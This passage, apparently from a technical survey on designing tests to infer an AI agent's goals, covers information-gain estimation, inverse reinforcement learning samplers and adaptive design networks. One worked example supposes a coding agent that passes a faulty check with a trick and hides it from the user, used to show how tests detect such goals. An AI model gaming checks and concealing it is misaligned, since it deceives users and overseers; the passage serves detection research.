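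Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure how much a neuron's responses reveal about a stimulus. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of the mouse auditory system, included randomly generated responses, which carry no information. The information estimated from them still rose with the number of response classes.

The obvious correction is to subtract the bias given by the formula. In the example, this gives almost zero bits with two classes but −0.95 bits with 50. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which measures information inside neural networks, got corrected values as low as −3.17 bits when it had too few samples for the number of classes. A negative result at least shows that something is wrong. The other corrections tried in the paper failed without any visible sign.

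The experimenter can also estimate the bias by shuffling. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* randomly reassigned the stimulus labels 100 times, recomputed the information each time, and subtracted the result from the original estimate. To test for goals, the experimenter would shuffle the goal labels across rollouts. This works well when a test doesn't distinguish the goals, but it underestimates the information from good tests. If goal A always leads to one outcome and goal B to another, the uncorrected estimate is 1 bit, which is right. Shuffling the 20 rollouts gives 0.04 bits on average, so the corrected estimate is 0.96 bits. With more classes the underestimate can be much larger, and *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, which describes software for brain recordings, reports severe underestimates in a simulation.

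In that simulation, plain counting needed about 100 trials per response class for each stimulus, while better corrections needed about three. By that standard, ten rollouts per goal are enough for about three outcome classes with a good correction, and 50 classes would need 150 rollouts per goal. More sophisticated estimators are unlikely to help much more. For entropy, *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) notes that the better estimators do about as well with n samples as counting does with n × ln n, so 100 samples would be about as good as 460 with counting.

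### Choosing the outcome classes

Fewer classes reduce the bias, but merging outcomes can discard information. Take the earlier repair test, in which a coding agent can use a trick to get past a faulty check. Suppose some agents mention the trick to the user and others hide it:

| Goal | Honest repair | Trick mentioned | Trick hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pass as many checks as possible | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

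Sorting the runs into "trick" and "no trick" gives an information gain of 0.30 bits, as before. Using all three classes gives 0.41 bits. With 50 runs per goal, the third class increases the counting bias by only about 0.007 bits, so it is worth including.

A better way to use two classes is to sort the runs into "trick hidden" and "everything else", which gives 0.40 bits, almost as much as using all three. Merging two outcomes loses nothing if the ratio between their probabilities is the same under every goal, and little if the ratios are similar. An honest repair is nine times as likely as a mentioned trick under the user goal, and three times as likely under the score goal. By contrast, a mentioned trick is equally likely under both goals, while a hidden trick is conclusive evidence for the score goal, so putting those two in one class wastes the strongest evidence in the test.

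The experimenter should fix the classes before looking at the rollouts. Someone who reads 20 transcripts and then draws the boundaries wherever behavior under the two goals happened to differ will find a difference even when none exists, and the formula for the bias doesn't account for choosing the boundaries this way. If the experimenter can't think of suitable classes in advance, they can use half of the rollouts to define the classes and the other half to compute the score.

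Comparisons between tests are also more reliable if each test has the same number of classes and rollouts, because the bias then adds a similar amount to every score and changes the ranking less. If the experimenter runs each of two surrogates ten times, the bias adds about a quarter of a bit more to the score of a test with ten classes than to the score of a test with four.

### Giving more rollouts to promising tests

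An experimenter with 500 proposed tests doesn't need an accurate score for all of them, only for those that might be the best. Bajgar and colleagues use an upper-confidence rule to decide where to add rollouts. They treat each rollout's contribution as a noisy measurement of the test's true gain and proceed as follows:

1. Run the same small number of rollouts in every test.
2. For each test, estimate the gain and the standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty about it.
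3. Run the next rollout in the test with the highest value of the estimate plus three standard deviations.
4. Update that test's figures, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose test P has an estimated gain of 0.30 bits with a standard deviation of 0.05, Q has 0.20 with 0.12, and R has 0.10 with 0.03. Adding three standard deviations to each estimate gives upper values of 0.45, 0.56 and 0.19, so the next rollout goes to Q. If more rollouts keep Q's estimate near 0.20 bits, its standard deviation shrinks, and P gets the next rollout once Q's upper value falls below 0.45. R probably gets no more rollouts, because its upper value is below the estimates for P and Q.

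In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the tests were starting squares on a grid with a random reward in every square. Choosing tests with the upper-confidence rule reduced uncertainty about the rewards as much as plain nested Monte Carlo did with about twice the budget. For the same number of rollouts, the rule increased computing time only from 6.2 to 6.6 seconds per step.

The rule reduces the number of rollouts but not the number of surrogate policies, because the first pass needs every goal's policy in every test. This was no problem for Bajgar and colleagues, because their policies covered all starting squares. But if each test is a new maze that needs its own trained surrogates, most of the computing happens before the first rollout, so the rule saves little.

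When the experimenter predicts behavior by running language models told to pursue each goal, rollouts account for nearly all of the computing. With 500 tests and 20 goals, doing 50 runs per prediction takes 500,000 runs. If the experimenter instead does five runs per prediction in every test, then 45 more per prediction in only the 50 most promising tests, the total is 95,000.

Counted scores need a correction before such a comparison. With 20 goals and two outcome classes, the formula gives a bias of 0.14 bits for five runs per goal and 0.01 bits for 50. Without a correction, the upper-confidence rule would keep selecting tests with few runs because their scores are inflated. More runs would gradually remove the inflation, but the experimenter would meanwhile use up the budget on poor tests.

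### Whole trajectories and single states

A test can be as short as one action. Bajgar and colleagues compared observing an expert's whole run from a chosen square with observing a single action in a chosen square. One run gave more information about the rewards than one action. But the runs averaged 8.8 steps, and observing about that many single actions, each in a separately chosen square, gave more information than one run. This is because a run passes through many squares where the expert's action gives little information about the rewards, while the experimenter can choose an informative square for every single-action query.

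On the grid where only the rewards of mud, water and lava were unknown, one action gave nearly as much information as a whole run, because almost all the information was in a few squares.

Single actions are also easier to score. If the action probabilities are known and the list of goals is short, a choice among five actions needs no rollouts, because the experimenter can put each goal's five probabilities directly into the entropy formula. Whether to test a single action then depends on how easily the experimenter can place the agent in a given state. This is simple on a grid, but for a coding agent it means inventing the files and message history of a half-finished task, and an agent may act differently after a history that isn't its own. The experimenter can instead let the coding agent work from the beginning and end the run soon after the decision where the goals lead to different actions.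 Later steps add nothing to the information gain if every goal's surrogate would act the same way in them.

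## Sharing one computation among many goals and tests

Even with carefully chosen rollouts, solving a separate planning problem for each of 20 goals in each of 500 environments takes 10,000 policies. These problems overlap a great deal, because a maze has the same walls whichever goal the agent has, and the coin goal means the same thing in every maze. Several methods use this overlap to do one large computation so that each later prediction takes little compute, which researchers call amortization.

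### Storing behavior for later

The simplest way to share a computation is to store its result. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) does this in a method that learns what a person wants by asking questions. Each question offers a few reward functions, and the person picks the one that leads to the behavior they like best. In one example, Alice is setting up a program that buys flights. One reward function would make it buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the method infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

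The method assumes that the person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the person's true reward for the resulting behavior). That behavior depends on the option but not on the true reward, so the same trajectories can be reused for every possible true reward. Mindermann and colleagues drew a pool of 100 reward functions, planned once for each, and stored the trajectories. They could then score these trajectories under a million possible true rewards without more planning, and choose each question by expected information gain.

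A pool of 100 reward functions allows about 75 million questions with five options each. Mindermann and colleagues built each question by adding the most informative option one at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In tests with a simulated person, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions. They argue that a small pool is enough because many reward functions lead to the same behavior.

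In a goal test, however, the agent acts on the unknown reward itself, so predicting its behavior normally requires planning for each candidate goal. An experimenter could still use a pool by assuming that the agent picks one of the stored trajectories, with probability proportional to exp(β × the goal's reward for that trajectory). Adding a goal would then take 100 short sums instead of a plan. This is worthwhile when there are thousands of possible reward functions, but with 20 goals it takes less work to plan for each one. The pool may also lack the behavior that a goal would produce. If no stored trajectory reaches the coin, for example, the method predicts that an agent with the coin goal will miss it.

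Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, store Q-values instead of trajectories. For each candidate goal, they run Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, for 500 practice runs. When they later observe an agent, they compare its actions with each goal's stored values. They acknowledge that learning these values takes more computation than calling a planner once per goal, but they do it only once, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's method calls a planner for every new run it interprets.

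Amado and colleagues tested both methods on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with four candidate goals per problem. Their best measure accepted or rejected goals correctly 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 68% to 86% for Ramírez and Geffner's method. The older method included the true goal in at least 92% of problems, but it did worse mainly because ties often led it to name other goals too. When the agent wasted four moves while stacking blocks and the observer saw only half of its actions, the older method was right 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the newer measure.

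The stored Q-values are also useful for choosing tests, but not with Amado and colleagues' rule for action probabilities, which divides each Q-value by the sum of the Q-values in that state. At the earlier fork, where the Q-values are 0.73 and 0.59, this rule gives the better branch a probability of only 0.55, and the expected information gain from one choice is 0.008 bits. The Boltzmann formula with a beta of 10 gives a probability of 0.80 and a gain of 0.28 bits. Dividing by the sum is good enough for ranking goals after a long run, but it would make almost every test look useless.

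Stored behavior is reliable only while the environment stays the same, so it can be reused across tests that differ only in where the agent starts, but not across tests in different mazes.

There is a partial exception when actions have deterministic outcomes, the goal is to reach some place, and the experimenter creates new tests only by adding walls. A wall can't create a shortcut, so a stored shortest route that doesn't cross a new wall is still the shortest. The experimenter has to plan again only for the routes that new walls block. The predicted probabilities may still be out of date, because a new wall may have blocked another route that was just as short.

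### From Q-values back to rewards

The basic sampler of Ramachandran and Amir may have to solve thousands of planning problems to infer a reward function. ValueWalk, a sampler introduced by Bajgar and colleagues in 2024, avoids this by proposing Q-values and computing the rewards from them.

The calculation starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally:

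Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Solving this for Q is hard because Q appears on both sides and inside a maximum. If Q is already known, the maximum is just the largest number in a list, and the reward follows by subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

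To write this for all states and actions at once, let P be a matrix with a row and a column for every pair of a state and an action. The entry in row (s, a) and column (s′, a′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′ if a′ is the best action in s′, and zero otherwise. Then

R = Q − γPQ = (I − γP)Q

where I is the identity matrix.

At the fork, stepping toward the coin has a Q-value of 0.729, and the best Q-value after that step is 0.81. The reward for the step is 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0, which is right, because only the coin gives a reward. If the sampler then proposes a Q-value of 0.829 for that step and leaves all the others unchanged, the reward for the step becomes 0.1. Being at the fork is now worth 0.1 more, but the Q-values of the moves that lead back to it have not changed, so each of those moves must have a penalty of 0.09. Changing one Q-value changes several rewards, but calculating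 them takes a few subtractions and no planning.

The sampler accepts or rejects each proposal according to how plausible the rewards are and how well the Q-values explain the agent's actions. The plausibility needs a correction, because the experimenter's prior is about rewards and the sampler moves among Q-values:

prior density of Q = prior density of (I − γP)Q × det(I − γP)

The determinant measures how much a region of Q-values shrinks when the sampler converts it into rewards. For example, if the only action in a state leads back to the same state, then R = 0.1 × Q, so a range of ten units of Q-value shrinks to one unit of reward. The determinant changes only when the best action changes in some state, and Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice.

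Because these steps are simple, the sampler can also calculate the direction in which a proposal becomes more probable. It uses a standard technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to make large moves that it is still likely to accept. The table shows how many seconds each method took per effective sample, a count that gives less weight to samples that resemble one another. PolicyWalk is Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, and the middle row is a version of it that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

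| Method | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and working backward from Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between the rewards the two methods inferred.

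ValueWalk can also represent Q-values with a neural network when there are too many states to list, but this is slow. On three simulated control tasks it took 2 to 19 hours, while an older approximate method called AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with a method called QVIRL. A neural network learns a bell-shaped distribution over the Q-values, including how the values of different actions vary together. The Bellman equation then converts this distribution into one over rewards. The equation includes a maximum over actions, and the larger of two bell-shaped quantities isn't itself bell-shaped. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that treats it as bell-shaped, with the correct mean and variance, and takes the actions two at a time.

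On 100 random 8-by-8 grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a square 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned from the raw images of two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. Given 20 expert runs of each game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards scored 20.0 and 740.

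QVIRL's predictions of behavior were less accurate than its intervals suggest. The total variation distance between its predicted action probabilities and ValueWalk's averaged 0.21, not much better than AVRIL's 0.25. These predictions are averages over all plausible rewards, so the error for a single goal could be smaller or larger. Still, errors of this size matter when choosing tests. If the predicted chances of reaching the coin in the coin test were 0.7 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the expected information gain would fall from 0.397 bits to 0.07.

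ValueWalk and QVIRL make it faster to interpret what an agent has already done. They don't help much with a new test environment, because the sampled Q-values apply only to the maze where the agent acted. In another maze, the experimenter has to compute Q-values from the rewards, which is the slow step. With 1,000 sampled rewards and 500 new mazes, that requires solving 500,000 planning problems. The methods also save no computation when the candidate goals form a short list, because their rewards are known from the start.

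Bajgar and colleagues converted sampled rewards into Q-values by planning in some of their grid experiments. They say this takes a lot of computation and doesn't extend to larger environments or to those with unknown rules. QVIRL chose informative tests, but these were starting positions in an environment whose Q-values it had already learned.

### Scoring environments by curvature

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues choose among new environments by planning for only one reward function, their current best estimate. They score each environment by how much the agent's behavior there would change if that estimate were slightly wrong.

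They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as

reward = θ₁ × (touches the coin) + θ₂ × (reaches the right end)

Let V(θ) be the highest total reward available in an environment, including a maximum-entropy agent's entropy bonus, as a function of the reward weights θ. If the coin's weight rises by a tiny amount, V rises by that amount times the expected number of coins the agent collects. The first derivatives of V are therefore the expected totals of the features. The second derivatives, or curvature, measure how quickly those totals change with the weights, and so how strongly the agent's behavior responds to its reward.

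The curvature can be estimated from runs of a single policy. In an environment without chance events, Villin and colleagues show that

curvature = β × covariance of the feature totals across the policy's runs

Suppose the agent makes one choice between the coin and the right end, and takes the coin with probability p. The curvature with respect to the coin's weight is β × p × (1 − p). With β = 10, it is 2.5 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and about 0.1 if it takes the coin 99% of the time. In a CoinRun training level, where the coin is at the right end, every successful run reaches both. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the agent's behavior, so the level gives no information about which of the two it wants.

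Randomness in outcomes also makes feature totals vary. Villin and colleagues remove this variation by comparing the expected totals before and after each action, which takes one extra calculation per policy but no planning.

The score also depends on what the learner already knows. It adds up the curvature of all the environments used so far, then compares the curvature of a new environment with this sum:

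score = log det(I + K^(−1/2) H K^(−1/2))

where H is the curvature in the new environment and K is the sum. Suppose earlier runs have given 10 units of information about coins and 1 unit about mud. One new environment offers 5 more units about coins, and another offers 2 about mud. If the two kinds of information are independent, the scores are log(1 + 5/10) = 0.41 and log(1 + 2/1) = 1.10, so the learner chooses the environment with the mud.

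With 500 environments, the curvature method computes 500 policies per round, compared with 10,000 for 20 candidate goals. Over ten rounds, with the first environment given, it computes 4,500 policies. The environment design method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose candidate list grows each round, would need 27,000. The curvature method has to compute its 500 policies again each round because the learner's estimate changes. An experimenter with a fixed list of 20 goals can compute the 10,000 policies once and reuse them, so after 20 rounds the curvature method no longer saves any computation.

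Villin and colleagues say that choosing the environment requires no extra planning, because estimating the reward has already produced the policies. Their estimation step does return a policy for every available environment, but the estimate itself uses only the environments in which the learner has watched the agent. If the learner has watched the agent in ten of 500 mazes, the policies for the other 490 are needed only to choose the environment, so computing them could be counted as extra planning.

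They compared the methods on random environments with 20 states. The learner could watch an expert in any of ten training environments and saw 100 runs in all. They then measured how much reward a policy trained on the learned reward function lost in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows this loss multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, the training environments all differ from one another to about the same degree, while the "unevenly different" sets contain some unlike any of the others.

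| How the learner chose environments | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature score after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Curvature score, all chosen in advance | 3.1 | 13.5 |

The warm-up goes through the environments in turn for the first third of the runs, because an early estimate can be badly wrong, but the score did even better without it. Watching the expert in only one environment gave the largest loss in both cases. The other methods differed little where the environments were evenly different. The curvature score beat environment design in both cases and takes less computation.

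The last row of the table is a version of the curvature score that saves computation by choosing environments without planning. It sets every weight to zero, which makes the agent act at random, and chooses the whole sequence of environments before the expert acts in any of them. On the unevenly different sets, it worked as well as the version with a warm-up. In a separate experiment with random mazes, it did worse than taking the mazes in turn, probably because an agent moving at random rarely reaches the goals.

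Curvature measures the effect of small errors in the estimate, but candidate goals are often far apart. Suppose early runs have led the learner to a firm but wrong estimate that the right end is worth 1 more than the coin. With a beta of 10, the estimated agent almost never takes the coin, so the curvature of the choice between them is only 0.0005, and the learner will avoid that test. But if the coin goal and the right-end goal were equally likely, the agent's choice would give almost a full bit of information about which goal it has. The method avoids one way of making this mistake, because it never adjusts the weights in directions that the environments so far give no information about. After ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the right end would still have equal weights, so the coin test would get a high score.

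The score also depends heavily on the maximum-entropy model. In their maze experiment, Villin and colleagues found that the rule often selected mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. Their simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that it equally valued all the squares it could reach. A trained agent may behave quite differently when it can't reach its goal. A learner watching the CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the wall would have wrongly inferred that it wanted something there.

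### Successor features

If all the candidate rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the experimenter can share a computation among them exactly, but only for a fixed policy. Write φ for the features of a step and θ for the weights, so that the reward of a step is θ · φ, the sum of each feature times its weight. The Q-value of an action, if the agent then follows the policy, is

Q(s, a) = E[θ · φ₀ + γ θ · φ₁ + γ² θ · φ₂ + …] = θ · E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = θ · ψ(s, a)

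The weights come out of the average because they are the same at every step. What remains, ψ, is the expected discounted total of each feature, and its entries are called successor features. The experimenter can compute them with a version of the Bellman equation that has no maximum:

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) ψ(s′, a′)

where π is the policy and the sum runs over next states and actions. With ψ in hand, finding the Q-values for another reward takes one multiplication per feature. The curvature score uses the same recursion without discounting, to separate the agent's choices from luck.

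A new goal usually requires a new policy, though, so the experimenter stores the successor features of several policies. For a new goal, the surrogate calculates the value of each action under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. The resulting policy is at least as good for that goal as any stored policy. Taking the best action once and then following the best stored policy is worth at least as much as following any stored policy from the start, and the same argument applies at each later state.

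Suppose the experimenter has trained one policy to seek the coin and one to seek the right end. At the fork, the successor features are:

| Action | Policy that seeks the coin | Policy that seeks the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the coin | coin 0.73, right end 0 | coin 0, right end 0.59 |
| Toward the right end | coin 0.59, right end 0 | coin 0, right end 0.73 |

Under a new goal, the coin is worth 1 and the right end is worth 2, and the run ends when the agent reaches either. The best value the agent can get is 1.46 if it first steps toward the right end, and 1.18 if it first steps toward the coin and then turns back to the right end. The surrogate goes right, which is optimal, although the experimenter did no planning computation for this goal.

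Suppose the fork also has a third branch that leads to a gem, and one candidate goal values only the gem. Neither stored policy touches the gem, so the surrogate assigns every action a value of zero under that goal and ranks the three branches equally. An agent with that goal would go straight to the gem, so the experimenter would underestimate how much the fork reveals about the goal. This error is less likely if the stored policies together visit every kind of object in the candidate goals, but a goal that requires collecting two objects in a particular order can still cause it.

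The features also have to include everything the goals depend on. "Reach the coin while holding the key" isn't a weighted sum of "reach the coin" and "hold the key", so it needs its own feature. An experimenter can always make each goal's reward a separate feature, but then 20 unrelated goals need about 20 policies, so the method saves no training. It works best when the goals are many mixtures of a few features. With five features and a thousand sampled weightings, the experimenter trains about five policies per environment instead of a thousand.

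The experimenter must recalculate successor features for each new environment. These totals depend on where actions lead, so moving a wall in a maze changes them.

### One network for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy is a single network that receives the goal as an input along with the state. Each training run has a randomly chosen goal, and the network learns to act according to the goal it receives. A run can also be reused to train the network on other goals, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. For example, a run that was meant to reach the coin but ended at the right-hand wall is a good example of how to reach the wall. Amado and colleagues trained each goal separately, but with the Q-learning they used, they could have trained all four goals on every run.

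Sharing a network makes training more efficient, but the network may not learn to distinguish between the goals. A network trained only on ordinary CoinRun levels can do well without using the goal input, so in the coin test it may run right whichever goal it is given. As with a surrogate for a single goal, training needs to include enough levels in which the goals conflict.

Forward-backward representations go further and prepare for every reward function before any goal is known. They start from the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after taking action a in state s, which we can write as M(s, a, s′). The Q-value for a reward function r is the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′. Training looks for two functions, F and B, whose outputs are vectors of some fixed length d, such that

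M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how common the state is in the training data and z is a vector of length d that labels a policy. That policy always takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z. When the experimenter has a reward function, one average gives its label:

z = Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)

Putting the approximation for M into the formula for the Q-value gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z. The policy labeled z therefore takes the best action according to its own Q-values, which is the condition for an optimal policy. If the approximation were exact, one training run would give an optimal policy for every possible reward.

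This method generally can't be exact, because d, the length of the vectors, is smaller than the number of states. In a maze with 100 squares and vectors of length 50, many different reward functions must have the same z, since 50 numbers can't encode 100 independent ones. Goals with the same z get the same predicted behavior in that maze, so a test that separates them appears to give no information. The differences that the vectors keep depend on training, but differences between neighboring squares are likely to be lost first, because an agent reaches neighboring squares in much the same way. The method is therefore a poor fit for a list of goals that includes both "stop at the coin" and "stop at the wall beside the coin".

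### One network for many environments

Each new environment still requires its own computation. A network can receive the layout as an input just as it can receive the goal, and Villin and colleagues suggest policies of this kind to reduce the computation needed to plan for many environments. Many trained agents already work this way. A CoinRun agent, for example, sees each new level on the screen and plays it without further training. After one long training run, a surrogate that takes both the goal and the layout can make all 10,000 predictions using only rollouts.

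Such a network has to do well on layouts unlike most of those it trained on, because good tests are often unusual. Suppose that under the coin goal it reaches the coin in the coin test only 70% of the time, instead of 90%, and its prediction for the right-end goal is correct. The expected information gain then falls from 0.397 bits to 0.19. If the network fell equally short in every test, the ranking might stay the same, but the network will probably do worst in the most unusual layouts, so those tests would get scores that are too low.

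Sharing a network may also prevent some errors caused by chance differences between separately trained surrogates. For example, a shared network is more likely to pass an obstacle on the same side under both goals. But a single network still shows only one of the habits the agent might have, so the experimenter needs an ensemble here too. Ten shared networks would replace 200 separate surrogates.

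The experimenter can check how far a shared network falls short by training separate surrogates for a few combinations of goal and test, ideally including some unusual layouts, and comparing their rewards with the shared network's. If the shared network is accurate enough to narrow 500 tests to 20, training separate surrogates for those 20 tests and all 20 goals takes 400 runs instead of 10,000.

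## Test-choosing policies trained on simulated agents

The methods so far reduce the computation needed for predictions, but the experimenter still has to score the proposed tests again after every result. A neural network can learn to choose the tests instead. It takes the results so far as input and outputs the next test. It learns to do this in advance by testing a very large number of simulated agents whose goals are known. Researchers call the network a design policy, because "design" is the statistical term for a test. The name "design network" avoids confusion with the agents' own policies.

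### Agents that can be run but not calculated

Training a design network requires a measure of how much a whole series of tests reveals about the goal. This measure is hard to compute when the surrogate is an implicit model. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster et al., 2021) describes such a model as a program that takes the unknown quantity, the test and some random numbers, and returns an outcome. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of all the random numbers that lead to it, and there is usually no practical way to compute this total.

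A trained agent can be an implicit model even if its network outputs a probability for each action. Suppose the experimenter records only how many steps a CoinRun agent takes to finish a level. The probability of any single trajectory is a simple product, but the probability of finishing in exactly 212 steps is a sum over every trajectory that does so, and there are too many to enumerate.

Counting outcomes works for one test with a few outcome classes, but not for a series of tests. Ten tests with three classes each have 59,049 possible sets of results, so almost every simulated session would be unique.

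### Matching goals with results

Ivanova and colleagues instead train a second network, called a critic, to recognize which goal goes with which results:

1. Draw a goal, run its surrogate in the tests, and record the results. The goal and the results form a matched pair.
2. Draw L other goals at random. Each of them forms a mismatched pair with the same results.
3. Let the critic score all L + 1 pairs, and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1.
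4. Adjust the critic to raise the share of the matched pair.

Each draw then gives an estimate in bits:

estimate = log₂(L + 1) + log₂(share of the matched pair)

With three comparison goals, a critic that guesses assigns the matched pair a share of 1/4, and the estimate is 0 bits. The estimate is 1.49 bits for a share of 0.7 and 2 bits for a share of 1.

Ivanova and colleagues prove that, for any critic, the average estimate can't exceed the true information gain, because the difference between the two is a KL divergence, which is never negative. A poor critic therefore makes the tests look less informative than they are, and training it raises the estimate toward the true value. The guarantee applies to new simulated sessions, but not to the sessions used for training, where a critic can memorize the answers and make the estimate too high.

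The share can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed log₂(L + 1) bits. The earlier contrastive estimate has the same kind of limit. Measuring a gain of 10 bits takes at least 1,023 comparison goals. Ivanova and colleagues also use a bound without this limit, but the variance of its estimates grows exponentially with the true gain.

With a short list, the experimenter can compare every goal once instead of drawing goals at random. The critic then becomes a classifier that gives each goal a probability, and for equally likely goals the bound is

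gain ≥ log₂(number of goals) + average of log₂(probability given to the true goal)

In the coin test, a classifier that gives the coin goal a probability of 0.82 after a hit and 0.11 after a miss has a bound equal to the true gain of 0.397 bits. An overconfident classifier that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a bound of only 0.29 bits.

### Training the design network

Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, introduced the design network for models whose outcome probabilities are known. They showed that the information from a whole session can be written as a single comparison between the probability of all the results under the true goal and their pooled probability. Training therefore never has to update the goal probabilities partway through a session. With a critic in place of the known probabilities, training for goal tests would work as follows:

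1. Draw a goal and one surrogate that pursues it.
2. Give the design network the history of the session, which is empty at first. The network outputs a test.
3. Run the surrogate in that test, and add the test and its result to the history.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the session reaches its planned length, such as ten tests.
5. Have the critic compare the drawn goal with the others, which gives an estimate of the information gained.
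6. Adjust both networks to raise the estimate, and start again with a new goal.

The critic raises the estimate by getting better at interpreting the results, and the design network raises it by choosing more informative tests.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to want the coin, a gem, the wall or the right end of the level, and the experimenter has three tests. Test F shows whether the agent wants an object or a place. Test G separates the gem goal from the other three, and Test H does the same for the wall goal. Any two tests fixed in advance give 1.5 bits of information about the goal. A design network can learn to start with F, then choose G if the agent wants an object and H if it wants a place, which always identifies the goal and so gives the full 2 bits.

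An experimenter who scores one test at a time would also find this plan, because F has the highest score at the start. But that method can miss tests that are useful only together, such as the earlier pair in which one test reveals the agent's color channel and the other its goal. Each of those tests scores zero alone, so the experimenter would choose a test that scores 0.03 bits instead. A design network is trained on the total score for the whole session, so it can learn that the pair gives a full bit.

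Step 1 draws a single surrogate for the whole session because a real agent keeps its habits from one test to the next. Foster and colleagues' original method multiplies the probabilities of separate results, which is correct only if the results are independent once the unknown is fixed. If the goal is the only unknown, ten left turns by the same agent would again count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Ivanova and colleagues' version doesn't need independent results, so it also handles an agent that remembers earlier tests.

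To improve the design network, both methods also need to calculate how a small change in a test would change the estimate, which is rarely possible with goal tests. The calculation works when a test is a measuring time or a position, but a maze either has a certain wall or doesn't, and a trained agent's run doesn't change smoothly with the layout. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (Lim, Novoseller et al., 2022) trains the design network by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward based on the same kind of bound. This method only requires running the simulator, and it did about as well as existing methods on three benchmarks.

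### Results on sources, money and infections

Foster and colleagues tested their design network on three problems. In the first, the experimenter measures the strength of a signal at 30 points to locate two hidden sources. In the second, the experimenter asks a person 20 questions, such as whether they would prefer £60 today or £100 in 90 days, to estimate how strongly they discount delayed rewards. In the third, the experimenter counts infected individuals at four chosen times to estimate an infection rate. The table gives the information gained in bits, and the figures for the first two problems are lower bounds.

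| Problem | Best series fixed in advance | Scoring one test at a time | Design network | Computing during a session, one at a time | Computing during a session, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources | 12.75 | 12.66 | 15.76 | 2.5 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| Money now or later | 3.63 | 6.43 | 7.24 | 25 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Infection rate | 2.92 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 32 minutes | 0.005 seconds |

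The network had a large advantage when early results showed where to look next. To find the sources, it searched in a spiral until it detected a strong signal, then took several measurements close together. In the infection problem, even a fixed series of measurements did nearly as well.

Surprisingly, the network beat a method that did hours of computing during each session. Foster and colleagues suggest that the slower method did worse because it doesn't plan ahead and because it has to approximate the updated probabilities after every result, which it may do badly. With a short list of goals and known outcome probabilities, no approximation would be needed, because the updated probabilities could be calculated exactly with Bayes' rule.

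Ivanova and colleagues' network, trained with a critic instead of known probabilities, gained 11.2 bits with ten measurements and two sources. A network trained with the true probabilities gained 11.5, and the best fixed series of measurements gained 8.0. The advantage over the fixed series shrank when the problem was too hard for ten measurements. With 20 unknown coordinates instead of four, the network gained 1.3 bits and the best fixed series 1.2. In a model of an epidemic whose outcome probabilities can't be computed, the network gained 5.6 bits and the best fixed series 5.4.

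### Retraining during a session

A design network trained once must handle every possible set of results, but after a few tests the experimenter has one particular set, which training may have barely covered. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, therefore train the network further partway through a session. They first compute how probable each value of the unknown is given the results so far, then continue training on simulated sessions that start from those probabilities and cover only the remaining tests.

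Suppose that after five tests, three of 20 goals have 95% of the probability. The network is then retrained mostly on simulated agents with those three goals, so it can specialize in telling them apart. Hedman and colleagues report that retraining led to better test choices than a fixed network and took much less computing than scoring every test during the session.

They also point out that these methods use the simulator both to produce the training sessions and to judge how informative they were. If the surrogates misrepresent the agent, the sessions and the judgments will both be wrong. Retraining on an agent's real results helps, but the new practice sessions still use the same surrogates.

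### Interpreting results and using earlier knowledge

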